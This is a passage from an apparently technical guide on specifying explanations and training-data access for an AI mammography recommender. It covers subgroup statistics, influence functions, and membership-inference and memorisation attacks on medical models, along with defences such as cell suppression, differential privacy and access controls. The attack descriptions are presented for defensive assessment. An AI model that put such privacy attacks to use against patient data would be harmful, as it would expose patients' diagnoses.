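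Published documentation of mammography data is poor. *Corrigendum to "Diversity, inclusivity and traceability of mammography datasets"* (2025) corrects a systematic review of 254 datasets that developers had used for AI in breast imaging. Of these, 190 were private, 36 had barriers that prevented access, and 28 were accessible. By the corrected count, 33 datasets (13%) reported race or ethnicity. Most of the datasets therefore could not supply the ethnicity breakdown that the FDA recommends disclosing.

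The review counted datasets rather than products on sale, and a manufacturer may tell a buyer more than it publishes, but the buyer usually depends on the manufacturer for this information. *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection* reports that most recent studies it reviewed used private or institutional data, which tend to be more varied and better annotated than public data but make results hard to reproduce. A hospital should therefore obtain the documentation before it signs a contract, and record any unanswered question as a finding about the product. Alderman and colleagues likewise regard missing information about a dataset's limitations as itself a limitation.

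### Results for women like this patient

A large dataset can contain very few patients of a particular kind. Suppose 25,000 of the 100,000 women were in their forties, and half of those had dense tissue. If 300 of these 12,500 also had a mother diagnosed before 50, only 0.3% of the data came from women like the patient in the running case.

One form of internal validation is cross-validation. The developer splits the cases into five parts, trains a network on four of them and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test. The most important result is sensitivity, which here means the share of women with cancer for whom the software ranked a further test above a return to annual mammograms. The results might be (invented figures):

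| Group | Women | Cancers | Further test ranked first | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 100,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 80% | 79% to 81% |
| In their forties, dense tissue | 12,500 | 300 | 225 | 75% | 70% to 80% |
| The same, with a mother diagnosed before 50 | 300 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 49% to 94% |

The confidence interval is the range of true sensitivities that are reasonably compatible with the result. A standard formula for it, the Wilson interval, is:

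[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed sensitivity, n is the number of cancers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 10, the interval is 49% to 94%. The simpler formula in many textbooks gives an upper limit of 105%, which is impossible.

The 80% in the last row matches the overall figure but offers little reassurance, because it is based on only ten cancers. The software might miss half the cancers in women like this patient. The middle row is more useful to the doctor. Its group resembles the patient less closely, but it shows fairly clearly that the software does worse for younger women with dense tissue than for women overall. The developer should report results for both the narrow and the wider group.

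The number of cancers limits the precision, not the number of women. To know a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points, the developer needs:

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62 cancers

At this group's rate of one cancer in 30 women, that means about 1,860 women instead of 300. The 300 women are enough for a usable estimate of false alarms, but they provide almost no information about missed cancers. If the software ranked a further test first for 58 of the 290 women without cancer, the false alarm rate would be 20%, with an interval of 16% to 25%.

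Many developers hold back a single set of test cases instead of using cross-validation. If this developer had held back a fifth of the data, the group would have contributed about 60 women and two cancers. Even if the software had caught both, the interval would have run from 34% to 100%.

A small group is a sign that the network may perform poorly for those patients, but it does not prove it. The network can learn about dense tissue from thousands of other women and about family history from thousands more, but it has little chance of learning anything specific to women who have both.

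Alderman and colleagues recommend choosing the important groups in advance, with advice from clinicians and people with relevant experience, and then searching for unexpected differences in others. The order matters because a search through 20 groups will turn up about one apparent difference by chance at the usual 95% level. If the developer has no data on a group, they should still list it in the table and note that the data are missing.

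### Comparison with a matched group

Software can show a clinician how one patient compares with a matched group from its database. One of the FDA's examples of software that satisfies Criterion 4 is for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a progressive lung disease. The software uses a patient's age and average daily steps to list follow-up options, such as an office visit, a chest CT or a breathing test. It also shows the doctor the patient's averages over time beside those of people in the database with similar age, disease severity and demographics. It lists limitations such as days without step counts or large variations between days.

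Comparing a patient with similar people works well because a doctor can interpret the comparison without trusting the algorithm. If the patient walks 2,000 steps a day and similar people walk 4,500 (invented figures), something may be wrong, whatever the software recommends.

The mammogram recommender has no such simple measurement, so its matched group would have to show what happened to similar women, which is easier to misread. Suppose that 120 of the 300 women had an ultrasound, which led to seven cancer diagnoses, and that the other 180 returned to annual mammograms, where three had cancer. The rates are 5.8% and 1.7%. The women's doctors probably ordered ultrasound for those who worried them most, and some of the other women may have had cancers that nobody had yet found, so the rates don't establish that ultrasound finds more than three times as many cancers, though a doctor might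 read them that way. The pneumonia data were misleading in the same way when asthmatic patients appeared to be at low risk.

The display should therefore show the software's record for the matched women, but not present their outcomes as a comparison between tests. It should also state the matching rule, such as "aged 42 to 52, dense tissue, mother diagnosed before 50". If too few women match, the software can drop a condition and show which one it dropped.

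A matched group doesn't explain the ranking, because the network never compared the patient with these women. The group therefore cannot replace the main reasons on the screen.

### Similar past cases

Doctors often reason from earlier patients, so a display of the five most similar past cases is appealing. The software needs a measure of similarity, and developers often take it from the network itself. In the hypothetical network, the second layer turns each patient into 1,000 numbers, called her internal representation. The distance between patients a and b is then:

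d(a, b) = √[ (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₀₀₀ − b₁₀₀₀)² ]

The software calculates this for every past case and displays the ones with the smallest distances.

Patients who are close by this measure need not be clinically similar, because training shapes the representation only to produce accurate scores. If the representation had two numbers instead of 1,000, the patient's might be (0.9, 0.2). A 68-year-old with fatty tissue and abnormal cells in an earlier biopsy might have (0.8, 0.3), a distance of 0.14 from the patient. A 47-year-old with dense tissue whose mother had cancer at 45 might have (0.5, 0.8), a distance of 0.72. The software would display the 68-year-old because the network makes the same recommendation for her and the patient, though for different reasons. The 47-year-old might be far away only because her clinic words its reports differently.

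A doctor shown the five training cases nearest to a patient may reject a good recommendation because the cases look irrelevant, or search for a resemblance that isn't there. Five cases are also a poor guide to risk. If two of the five had cancer, the doctor may remember a 40% risk, although the rate among all similar women is about 3%. The software will always find five nearest cases, even for a patient unlike anyone in the data, so it would have to show how near they are.

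Choosing cases by clinical rules avoids the problem with the representation, but it produces only a handful of examples from the matched group. These examples are vivid but add no evidence, and a detailed case can expose the woman it describes. Some models, however, make their recommendation by comparing the patient with stored cases, and for these models the nearest cases are the reason for the recommendation.

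A hospital that wants this function should test it first. For each of 100 patients, two radiologists could compare a case the software retrieved with one drawn at random from women who received the same recommendation, without knowing which is which. If they do not clearly prefer the retrieved cases, the function is matching women by recommendation rather than by clinical problem.

### The training cases behind a recommendation

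Data attribution is the attempt to identify which training cases made the network produce a particular output. A case matters if the score would have been different had the developer trained the network without it.

Retraining once for each of 100,000 cases is impractical, so influence functions estimate the result from the network as it stands:

change in s(x) if z is left out ≈ (1/n) ∇s(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

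Here s(x) is the patient's score for ultrasound, z is a training case, n is the number of training cases, and L(z) is the network's error on case z. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how that error responds to a small increase in each weight, and ∇s(x) lists the same for the patient's score. The table H records how sharply the average error curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, is used to estimate how far each weight would move if a case were removed. A case is influential if removing it would move weights that affect this patient's score.

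An example with a single weight shows the scale. Suppose ∇s(x) is 0.8, H is 2 and ∇L(z) is −3. Then:

(1/100,000) × 0.8 × ½ × (−3) = −0.000012

Even the most influential case in a large training dataset may make no practical difference to a recommendation. For example, leaving it out of the training data might lower a patient's score only from 0.70 to 0.699988. A doctor who sees that case labelled "the case behind this result" would be misled.

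The formula also depends on several approximations:

- It assumes that training stopped at a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error. Developers often stop earlier.
- It assumes that the effect of removing a case follows a straight line. This is more reasonable for one case than for a thousand.
- H is too large to use directly. For 1,500,000 weights it has 2.25 trillion entries, or about 9 terabytes. Software therefore simplifies it, for example by ignoring most of the entries or looking only at the last layer, and usually adds a constant so that an inverse exists.

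Researchers test the estimates by training many networks on random subsets of the data, using the estimates to predict each network's output, and comparing the predictions with the actual outputs. Agreement is usually close for simple models such as logistic regression but much weaker for deep networks, where it varies with the size of the network and the simplifications used. Averaging over several separately trained networks helps, but multiplies the computation required.

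Two networks trained on identical data from different random starting weights might give the patient scores that differ by 0.02, more than 1,600 times the effect of the single case above. No doctor could use an estimate of that effect to decide about an ultrasound.

Attribution is more useful to developers, who can use it to find mislabelled cases, since these often have an unusually large influence. For groups of cases, developers can retrain the network without the group instead of approximating its influence. With ten clinics, they can train ten networks, each without one clinic's data, and repeat this a few times to allow for chance. If leaving out one clinic reverses the ranking for many patients, the software depends too heavily on that clinic's habits. A hospital assessor can understand this result and should ask for it.

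### Who needs the records themselves

With access to the records, an auditor could check whether the summary is true. The auditor could draw 200 cases at random, compare their labels with the biopsy results, and find any cancers the developer had recorded as healthy. The auditor could also confirm that no woman appears in both the development and validation data. A doctor seeing a patient can do neither, and she couldn't work out from the individual records what the network had learned from them.

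This division of labour matches the IEEE draft, which puts detailed provenance in the levels for safety certifiers, not users. According to Winfield and colleagues, certifiers may also need the source code and anything else needed to repeat the developer's tests. They need more evidence for more critical systems, so an autopilot requires far more than software that recommends music. A recommender that affects whether a doctor finds a cancer should require an amount closer to the autopilot's.

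Hospital assessors fall between the two groups. They have weeks rather than minutes to decide, and their decision affects every patient, but they rarely have the staff to inspect raw data. They can rely on an independent auditor to inspect it.

| Form of access | Clinicians | Hospital assessors | Regulators and certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written summary | One page in plain language | Full documentation | Full documentation, with evidence |
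| Counts and results by group | The groups their own patients belong to | All groups, with intervals | All groups, with the means to recalculate them |
| Matched group | On request | The matching rules and a test of them | The same |
| Similar past cases | Only if the function passes a blind test | The test results | The test results |
| Influence of training data | No | Results of leaving out each clinic | The same, and individual cases if they suspect a fault |
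| Records | No | Through an independent auditor | A sample or all, under strict controls |

For the 47-year-old patient, the doctor would read that the data included few women like her, that the software catches about 75% of cancers in younger women with dense tissue, and that the rate for women who also have her family history is unknown. That is enough for the doctor to avoid treating a low ranking for ultrasound as reassurance, and she can learn it without opening another woman's record.

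The fifth line of the specification is therefore:

> The developer shall give clinicians a one-page summary of the sources, dates, labels, exclusions and known limitations of the training and validation data, and shall update it whenever the model is retrained or a new fault is discovered. For each group that the hospital names, the developer shall report the number of women and cancers, and the sensitivity and false alarm rate with 95% confidence intervals, all on cases not used in training. On request, the software shall show these results for a group matched to the patient and explain the matching rule. If the matched group contains fewer than 60 cancers, the software shall also show results for a wider group. The developer shall give the hospital's assessors documentation that follows the STANDING Together recommendations, with a reason for each omission, and the results of retraining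 the model with each clinic's data left out in turn. It shall let an independent auditor check a sample of records. The hospital does not require the developer to show clinicians similar past cases, influential training cases or individual records.

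## Protecting patients whose records an explanation could expose

The specification prevents clinicians from seeing individual training records, but the counts, reasons and confidence figures they do see come from those records and can reveal something about the women in them. Each safeguard against this also removes some information a doctor could have used.

### How disclosure happens

Re-identification means linking a record without a name to the person it describes. It is one of several ways in which software can expose a patient:

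- Someone recognises a displayed case. If the screen shows "46, dense tissue, mother and aunt with breast cancer, biopsy at the Northside clinic in 2019", a nurse from that area may know who the woman is, and will then learn her biopsy result.
- A small count singles someone out. If a table shows that the only woman under 35 at a clinic had cancer, anyone who knows she went there learns her diagnosis.
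- The software's answers reveal that a person's record was in the training data. This is membership inference. A network usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so an unusually confident answer about a woman suggests that it has met her record before.
- A generative model, which produces new text, records or images, repeats a record from its training data.

The harm from membership inference depends on who is in the data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* gives the example of a model that predicts whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so membership reveals the diagnosis. Membership in the mammogram recommender's data reveals only that a woman had a mammogram at one of ten clinics, which is much less sensitive.

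### Explanations that display training records

The clearest evidence of risk concerns explanations that list the training cases that most influenced an output. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) trained simple models on 2,000 records at a time. One dataset came from diabetic patients at 130 US hospitals. They entered each training patient's details and checked whether that patient's own record was among the most influential.

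The explanation included the patient's own record in 33% of cases when it listed one record, 63% when it listed five, and 75% when it listed ten. Children under 10 made up only 0.2% of the data, and a list of five exposed all of them. Each training set had only about four such children, so the exact rate is unreliable. But unusual entries were also more exposed, with some exceptions, in the two other datasets, one of census records and one of photographs of dogs and fish.

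As the training set grew, the share of exposed patients fell slowly, but their number rose. The share might be much lower for a neural network trained on 100,000 cases, which the researchers did not test. But a single request for a list of influential cases always exposes the patients on it. The hospital has already decided not to show clinicians such cases because they explain so little, and privacy is a second reason not to show them.

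### Explanations that give reasons

A list of reasons contains nobody else's record, so an attacker has to look for indirect signs that a person's record was used in training. Shokri and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on six datasets, telling the attacker that half of the people being tested were in the training data. The most revealing explanations used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. These responses tend to be weaker for training cases because training pushes the network towards confident predictions about them.

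The attack worked on records of hospital stays in Texas, where the network was right for 98% of its training cases but only 52% of new ones. It did no better than guessing on the records of diabetic patients, where the figures were 64% and 61%. A large gap between the two figures means the network has memorised cases instead of learning general patterns, a fault called overfitting. Preventing overfitting therefore improves both accuracy and privacy.

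Explanations that work by changing inputs and rerunning the network did not help the attacker in any of Shokri and colleagues' experiments. The recommender uses a method of this type, Shapley values, but they did not test it. They warn that such methods may protect privacy only because the network is queried with unrealistic records, which makes the explanations less faithful. The hospital's requirement for a plausible baseline patient could therefore weaken this protection slightly.

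An attacker can often learn more from other information than from the explanation. In the same experiments, the network's scores alone helped an attacker nearly as much as knowing its exact error on each case, and adding the explanation to the strongest other source of information did not improve the attack. The recommender displays a rounded confidence and up to three reasons in words, which reveals less than the full list of numbers the researchers used.

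Other kinds of explanation have their own risks. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports that a readable model built to imitate an opaque one can leak more than the original about which records were in the training data. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes attacks that use Shapley values to reconstruct the model's inputs. Those inputs are data about the patient being assessed, so a stored explanation needs the same protection as the patient's record.

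### Averages that hide the most exposed patients

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured the risk of membership inference for each patient and found that averages can severely understate the risk to individuals. They also found that larger models put many more patients at high risk and that under-represented groups are disproportionately exposed. Early studies of medical models had suggested that membership inference barely worked, but they measured the average risk across all patients, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

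Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used a similar method on chest X-rays from 15,000 patients. They trained 200 versions of the final stage of an existing image network, each on a random half of the patients in the audit, so that they could compare each patient's scores between versions trained with and without that patient's images.

| Final stage | Accuracy on new patients (AUC) | Success of the attack (AUC) | Patients with an individual attack AUC of at least 0.9 |
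|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weighted sum | 0.772 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| Small neural network | 0.766 | 0.907 | 59.6% |

The simpler version was at least as accurate and exposed far fewer patients. The image network's earlier training had included this dataset, so the results may overstate the risk, but the pattern was similar on a second dataset (1.5% against 16.8%). A hospital can therefore ask a developer to justify a larger network on privacy grounds as well as clinical ones.

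These attacks are harder outside a laboratory. An outsider would need the woman's details, access to the software, and enough similar data to train comparison models. She would also have to know how likely the woman was to be in the data in the first place. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 non-members, the attack on the small neural network identified 12.4% of members. If half of the people tested are members, more than 99% of its flags are correct. But suppose an attacker tests 100,000 women, of whom only 1,000 were in the data:

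0.124 × 1,000 = 124 correct flags

0.001 × 99,000 = 99 false flags

Only 56% of the flags would be correct. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that an inference threatens privacy only if it is unequivocal, that these attacks very rarely produce such inferences, and that relying on the attacks can lead developers to sacrifice accuracy unnecessarily. This objection is strong for the mammogram recommender but weaker for a model trained on patients with one rare disease at one hospital, because an attacker may already know that a particular patient is likely to be in the data.

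### Images and models that repeat records

Removing the name from an image may not make it anonymous. In *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021) trained a network to judge whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, using a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. The network was right about 95.6% of 100,000 test pairs. A related system searched the collection for the image most similar to a given X-ray, and its first result was from the same patient 99.6% of the time. An earlier version of the pair-matching network recognised 86% of matching pairs even when the images were taken 12 years apart.

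The method needs an X-ray of a known person, which hospital staff have and most outsiders do not. It is also less reliable for deciding whether a person is in a collection at all, because the network wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different people. At that rate, comparing one X-ray with 100,000 images from other people would produce about 1,800 false matches. If the developer extended the mammogram recommender to read images, the hospital should assume that a displayed mammogram could identify a woman until someone shows otherwise.

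Generative models can reproduce whole images from their training data. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained image generators on four sets of scans and had each produce as many images as it had been trained on. On average, the generators reproduced 37.2% of the training images, and 68.7% of the images they produced were copies. An automated detector identified the copies, and the researchers found some mistakes when they checked its results by hand. The training sets were small, from 242 to 10,000 images, and larger sets reduced copying.

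The evidence for models that generate health records is more reassuring. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) tested a model that continues a patient's record from its first entries. The model did not reveal sensitive diagnoses when given only the age of a patient in the training data. When given the first 50 entries, with anything directly related to the diagnosis removed, it predicted a mental health diagnosis for 202 patients and was right for 72% of them.

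Many of these predictions probably came from sound medical inference rather than memorisation. For example, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell. But it also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old when given little except a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues change personal details such as age and run the model again to distinguish inference from memorisation. If the prediction disappears after a small change, the model may have memorised the individual.

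### Outsiders and authorised clinicians

Most of these experiments assume an attacker who can send unlimited queries and receives exact numbers. This assumption fits an outsider using a public service or someone who has obtained a copy of the model, but not a doctor who enters her own patients' data and reads three reasons in words. The doctor also has little use for membership inference, because she can already read her patients' records.

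Three of the risks do apply to her. She may recognise a patient from a displayed case or a small count without trying to. She also has the named X-rays that Packhäuser and colleagues' method requires. A model that generates records could also reveal something that the hospital's access rules hide from her. For example, a physiotherapist who can see the first 50 entries in a patient's record, but not the psychiatric notes, has roughly the information that Tonekaboni and colleagues gave their model.

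The risk that an explanation exposes patients' records to clinicians depends mainly on what the software displays. For outsiders, the risk depends on who can use the software and how the developer trained its model.

### Minimum cell sizes

The simplest safeguard for a table is to hide counts below a threshold. Suppose the hospital hides any count from 1 to 9, and the developer reports the ethnicity of the 300 women in their forties with dense tissue and a mother diagnosed before 50 (invented figures):

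| Ethnic group | Women | Small count hidden | Second count also hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Black | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Hispanic | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Asian | 15 | 15 | Hidden |
| Native American | 3 | Hidden | Hidden |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Hiding only the 3 achieves nothing, because a reader can subtract the other groups from the total:

300 − 190 − 62 − 30 − 15 = 3

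The developer therefore has to hide a second count. The reader can then work out only that the two hidden groups contain 18 women in total. As a result, doctors with Asian patients lose a count that was large enough to publish.

The matched groups in the fifth line of the specification create a similar problem. If a doctor sees 14 cancers among 320 women aged 42 to 52, then 13 among the 319 aged 42 to 51, she learns that the only 52-year-old had cancer, even though neither count was small enough to hide. The software can prevent this by using fixed age bands, such as 40 to 49, instead of building a new group around each patient. The match will be slightly worse for patients near the edge of a band.

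A large count can also reveal a diagnosis. If all 40 women in a group had cancer, anyone who knows that a woman belongs to the group knows her diagnosis. The developer should merge such a group with another.

With the mammogram recommender, the doctor loses little useful information to this safeguard. The software detected eight of the ten cancers among women with the patient's family history, so the rule hides both counts, the eight detected and the two missed. It must also hide the 80% detection rate, since a reader could use it to recover the counts. But a rate based on ten cancers was already too imprecise to be useful, and the doctor still sees the result for the wider group.

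### Differential privacy

Hiding small counts does not protect against someone who combines many tables or already knows a lot about a patient. Differential privacy adds random noise so that no result depends much on any one person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular woman's record. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

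Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely the woman's record can make any result. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. The table shows the maximum rise in an attacker's belief that she is in the data after the attacker sees one result. The last column shows the noise required by a standard method for counts, which draws it from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε.

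| ε | e^ε | Belief starting at 50% | Belief starting at 1% | Range of the noise in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | ±30 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% | ±3 |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% | ±0.6 |

A developer's claim to use differential privacy therefore means little without the value of ε.

With ε at 1, the noise might turn the 225 cancers caught and 75 missed among younger women with dense tissue into 224 and 77. The software's sensitivity would then appear as 74% instead of 75%, which would not affect any doctor's decision. If the noise turned the eight caught and two missed in the smaller group into seven and four, the sensitivity would appear as 64% instead of 80%.

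The values of ε add up when a woman's record contributes to several results. Each cancer is either caught or missed, so the total ε for those two counts is 1. But women in the smaller group also belong to the larger one, so publishing both sets of results raises their total to 2. The software must also store each noisy count and reuse it. If it drew new noise for every request, someone could ask repeatedly and average the noise away.

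Developers can also apply differential privacy during training, by limiting how far any one case can move the weights and adding noise at each step. This usually meets a slightly looser definition of differential privacy, which adds a small allowance called δ. It protects everything that depends only on the trained network, including its scores and counterfactuals, but not explanations that retrieve similar cases from the records.

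Researchers differ on whether private training makes a model less useful. Georg Kaissis, one of Knolle's co-authors, says in a statement from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026) that the small modifications do not affect the model's calculations. *A Critical Review* and *DeepLeak* both report that private training makes models less useful. The hospital can settle the question for a particular product by asking the developer to train it with and without private training and compare how many cancers each version misses. Because membership reveals so little in this case, private training would not be justified if it led to even a few more missed cancers.

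### Synthetic and altered cases

Example cases can help a doctor learn how the software behaves, and they do not have to be real. The safest kind is a patient invented by a clinician. The developer can run the recommender on the invented patient's details and show its real output. But an invented patient has no outcome, so the example cannot show whether the recommendation was right.

Altering a real record is a poor compromise. A nurse may still recognise the woman if her age is changed from 46 to 48. Changing her family history may produce a combination that no doctor would believe. The altered record also still looks like evidence from a real patient, although it no longer is.

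A generative model can produce many examples quickly, but Dar and colleagues show that its synthetic patients may be copies of training records. The developer should measure how close each generated case is to its nearest training record, and reject any that is closer than real patients outside the training data usually are. Careless de-identification can make copying worse. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) links memorisation in a chest X-ray generator to traces that de-identification left in the text prompts.

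### Controlling access

Access controls limit who can request an explanation without changing the explanation itself. A hospital can allow a doctor to run the recommender only for patients in her care, which stops her from entering a neighbour's details to see how it responds. She may have a legitimate reason to look up someone else, such as advising a colleague, so the software should let her continue after she records why.

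Limiting queries slows attacks on the network. A doctor who reviews 30 recommendations and asks a few "what if?" questions would never notice a limit of 500 a day, whereas an attacker mapping the network's behaviour might need many thousands. But a limit does not protect records that the software displays. In one of Shokri and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 random queries that each returned ten training records exposed real people's records, though only about 3% of the hospital data.

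The hospital can also detect misuse by reviewing the log it already keeps for investigations. A monthly check for unusual patterns, such as one account changing a single patient's details 200 times, would take little staff time.

Auditors need the records themselves. They can work in a secure room, or on a remote system with equivalent controls, where they can analyse the data but not copy it, and where someone checks their results for small counts before releasing them. This is slower than sending them a file. An auditor who wants to compare labels with biopsy results also needs to find the original records, and the developer's copy may no longer identify the women. The clinics that supplied the data can keep the key and do the matching.

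### Rare diseases and minorities

Doctors often most need to see the training data when the patients in it are easiest to identify. Suppose a patient has a rare inherited syndrome that greatly raises her risk of breast cancer, and the training data include only four women with it. Her doctor has good reason to doubt the system's recommendation and would learn a lot from those four cases. But few women in the region have the syndrome, so other clinicians may know these four personally.

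Several safeguards also work worst for patients with unusual records. Minimum cell sizes hide their results first. Noise of ±3 barely changes a count of 300 but makes a count of 4 unreliable. Private training limits the influence of unusual cases, so the network may learn less about the patients for whom it already has the least data.

Patients in small groups are also more exposed to attacks on the network. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that the smallest groups were the most vulnerable to membership inference in every dataset and model it tested. Removing ethnicity and age from the data does not solve this. When Askari and Golnari erased most of the demographic information from their networks' inputs, the leakage did not change. It depended more on the design of the network's final stage, the length of training and how unusual the patient was. *On the Fairness of Privacy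 Protection* (2025) reports that adjusting private training for each group narrowed the differences in risk while preserving accuracy, but a hospital would need to see this result repeated on clinical data.

The software can still tell the doctor that it learned from fewer than ten women with the syndrome and has no reliable results for them, which is what she most needs to know. For more information, she needs a specialist centre, where a doctor may have treated dozens of similar patients and can describe what usually happens without showing anyone's record. Some patients will also agree to share their cases for this purpose.

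### HIPAA

In the United States, the main limits come from the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. The rule lets providers use and share a patient's information for treatment without the patient's written authorisation, and the Department of Health and Human Services interprets this to include treating another patient. A doctor could, for example, obtain a mother's pathology report to help assess her daughter's risk.

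This permission is a weak basis for displaying training cases. It applies to providers, but a developer holds the recommender's records, which came from ten clinics. If the developer handles the records on the clinics' behalf, it can do only what its contracts with the clinics allow. A hospital must also limit staff access to what each role needs, and a doctor rarely needs another patient's record to decide about an ultrasound.

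De-identified data fall outside the Privacy Rule. A developer can de-identify records in either of two ways:

- Remove 18 types of identifier, including names, most geographic details below the level of a state, all dates except the year, and exact ages over 89. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.
- Have a qualified expert determine and document that the risk of identification is very small.

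A patient can still be recognisable after the 18 identifiers are removed, for example from a record that describes a 47-year-old with dense tissue, a mother diagnosed at 44 and a rare syndrome. *Building an Ethical and Trustworthy Biomedical AI Ecosystem* describes research in which attackers identified people's records from only imprecise background knowledge. A hospital that wants to display anything about individuals should therefore require the expert's assessment, and the expert should consider what local clinicians already know.

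Otherwise, the patient has to sign an authorisation, which she can revoke, stating what information will be shared, with whom, for what purpose and until when. It is realistic to ask this of five women whose cases would make good teaching examples, though not of 100,000.

### The GDPR

The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of healthcare by professionals bound by secrecy. A hospital could argue that showing a past case to another patient's doctor is part of providing care. But the regulation also requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need, so the argument fails if a summary would serve the doctor as well as the record. As a rule, organisations also may not reuse data for an incompatible purpose. National laws can add conditions, so what is allowed may differ between member states.

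The European test for anonymity is also broader than HIPAA's list of identifiers. Replacing a name with a code is pseudonymisation, and the GDPR still treats the record as personal data when someone can link it back to the patient. Data are anonymous only if nobody could identify the patient by means reasonably likely to be used. The European Data Protection Board applied the same test to AI models in a 2024 opinion, so a trained network can count as personal data if people can extract information about patients from it. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) argues that the best measure for this purpose is how many people an attack correctly identifies while wrongly identifying very few, as in the 12.4% above.

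A patient can withdraw consent at any time. The hospital can then stop displaying her case, but it cannot undo the disclosure to clinicians who have already read it. Consent therefore works for a few chosen examples but not for a function that might display any of 100,000 records.

### Access for the mammogram recommender

| Who | What they can see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor deciding on follow-up | Her own patient's record and explanations, the data summary, results for fixed groups, and invented example cases | Only for patients in her care, unless she records a reason |
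| Hospital assessors | Full documentation, results for all groups, and privacy test results | Small counts hidden or merged |
| Independent auditor | A sample of training records without names | In a secure room, with checks on anything that leaves it |
| Clinics that supplied the data | Their own patients' original records | Match sampled cases to biopsy results for the auditor |
| Developer's support staff | Log entries for a reported fault, without the patient's name | Temporary access, which the hospital approves |
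| Regulators and investigators | What their legal powers cover, including the log for the case concerned | The hospital records each disclosure |
| Patient | Her own record and the explanations of her recommendations | No information about other individuals |
| General public | The written data summary | No access to the recommender |

The sixth line of the specification is therefore:

> The recommender shall not show clinicians real or altered training records. Any example cases shall describe invented patients, and the developer shall check that generated cases are not copies of training records. Results shall use fixed groups, shall not show any count from 1 to 9, and shall not allow anyone to calculate a hidden count or diagnosis. If too few patients resemble the current one, the software shall display a notice and the name of a specialist whom the clinician can consult. Before release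 and after every retraining, the developer shall test for membership inference for each patient, report the results by group, and justify any design that exposes more patients than a simpler one of similar accuracy. If the developer uses differential privacy, it shall state the total ε and the effect on missed cancers. The hospital shall limit use to clinicians caring for the patient, except for a recorded reason, and shall review the access log monthly. Auditors shall examine training records only under secure conditions. The developer shall document its legal basis under HIPAA or the GDPR for every use of those records.

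## Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An explanation can be faithful, quick to read and safe for the patients in the training data without helping a doctor choose the right follow-up. The technical tests in the specification cover only the software, so they cannot show how doctors use the explanations. Researchers study this by giving clinicians recommendations with and without explanations and comparing their decisions.

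### Trust, agreement and accuracy

These experiments report four different outcomes:

- trust, which clinicians usually rate on a questionnaire
- agreement, the share of decisions that match the recommendation
- accuracy when the system is right
- accuracy when the system is wrong

An explanation that only makes clinicians more likely to follow the system raises their trust, their agreement with it and their accuracy when its recommendation is correct, but lowers their accuracy when it is wrong. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians agreed with the system on 77.1% of images when they saw its diagnosis alone and 79.5% when they also saw an explanation. This increase would help patients only if the additional agreement was with correct diagnoses.

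To measure reliance directly, researchers ask for a decision before the clinician sees the recommendation and again afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the first decision already matches the advice. The informative cases are those in which one was right and the other wrong:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer / all wrong first answers where the AI was right

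relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / all right first answers where the AI was wrong

Appropriate reliance means that AI reliance and self-reliance are both close to 100%. A doctor who follows every recommendation scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and a doctor who ignores them all scores the reverse.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, found that most studies recruit crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. The results of these studies may not apply to doctors, so the evidence below comes mainly from studies of clinicians.

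### Three studies from 2023

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes (short descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure. From the symptoms, test results and chest X-ray, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were to be the cause. They assessed two vignettes without AI, three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

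Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

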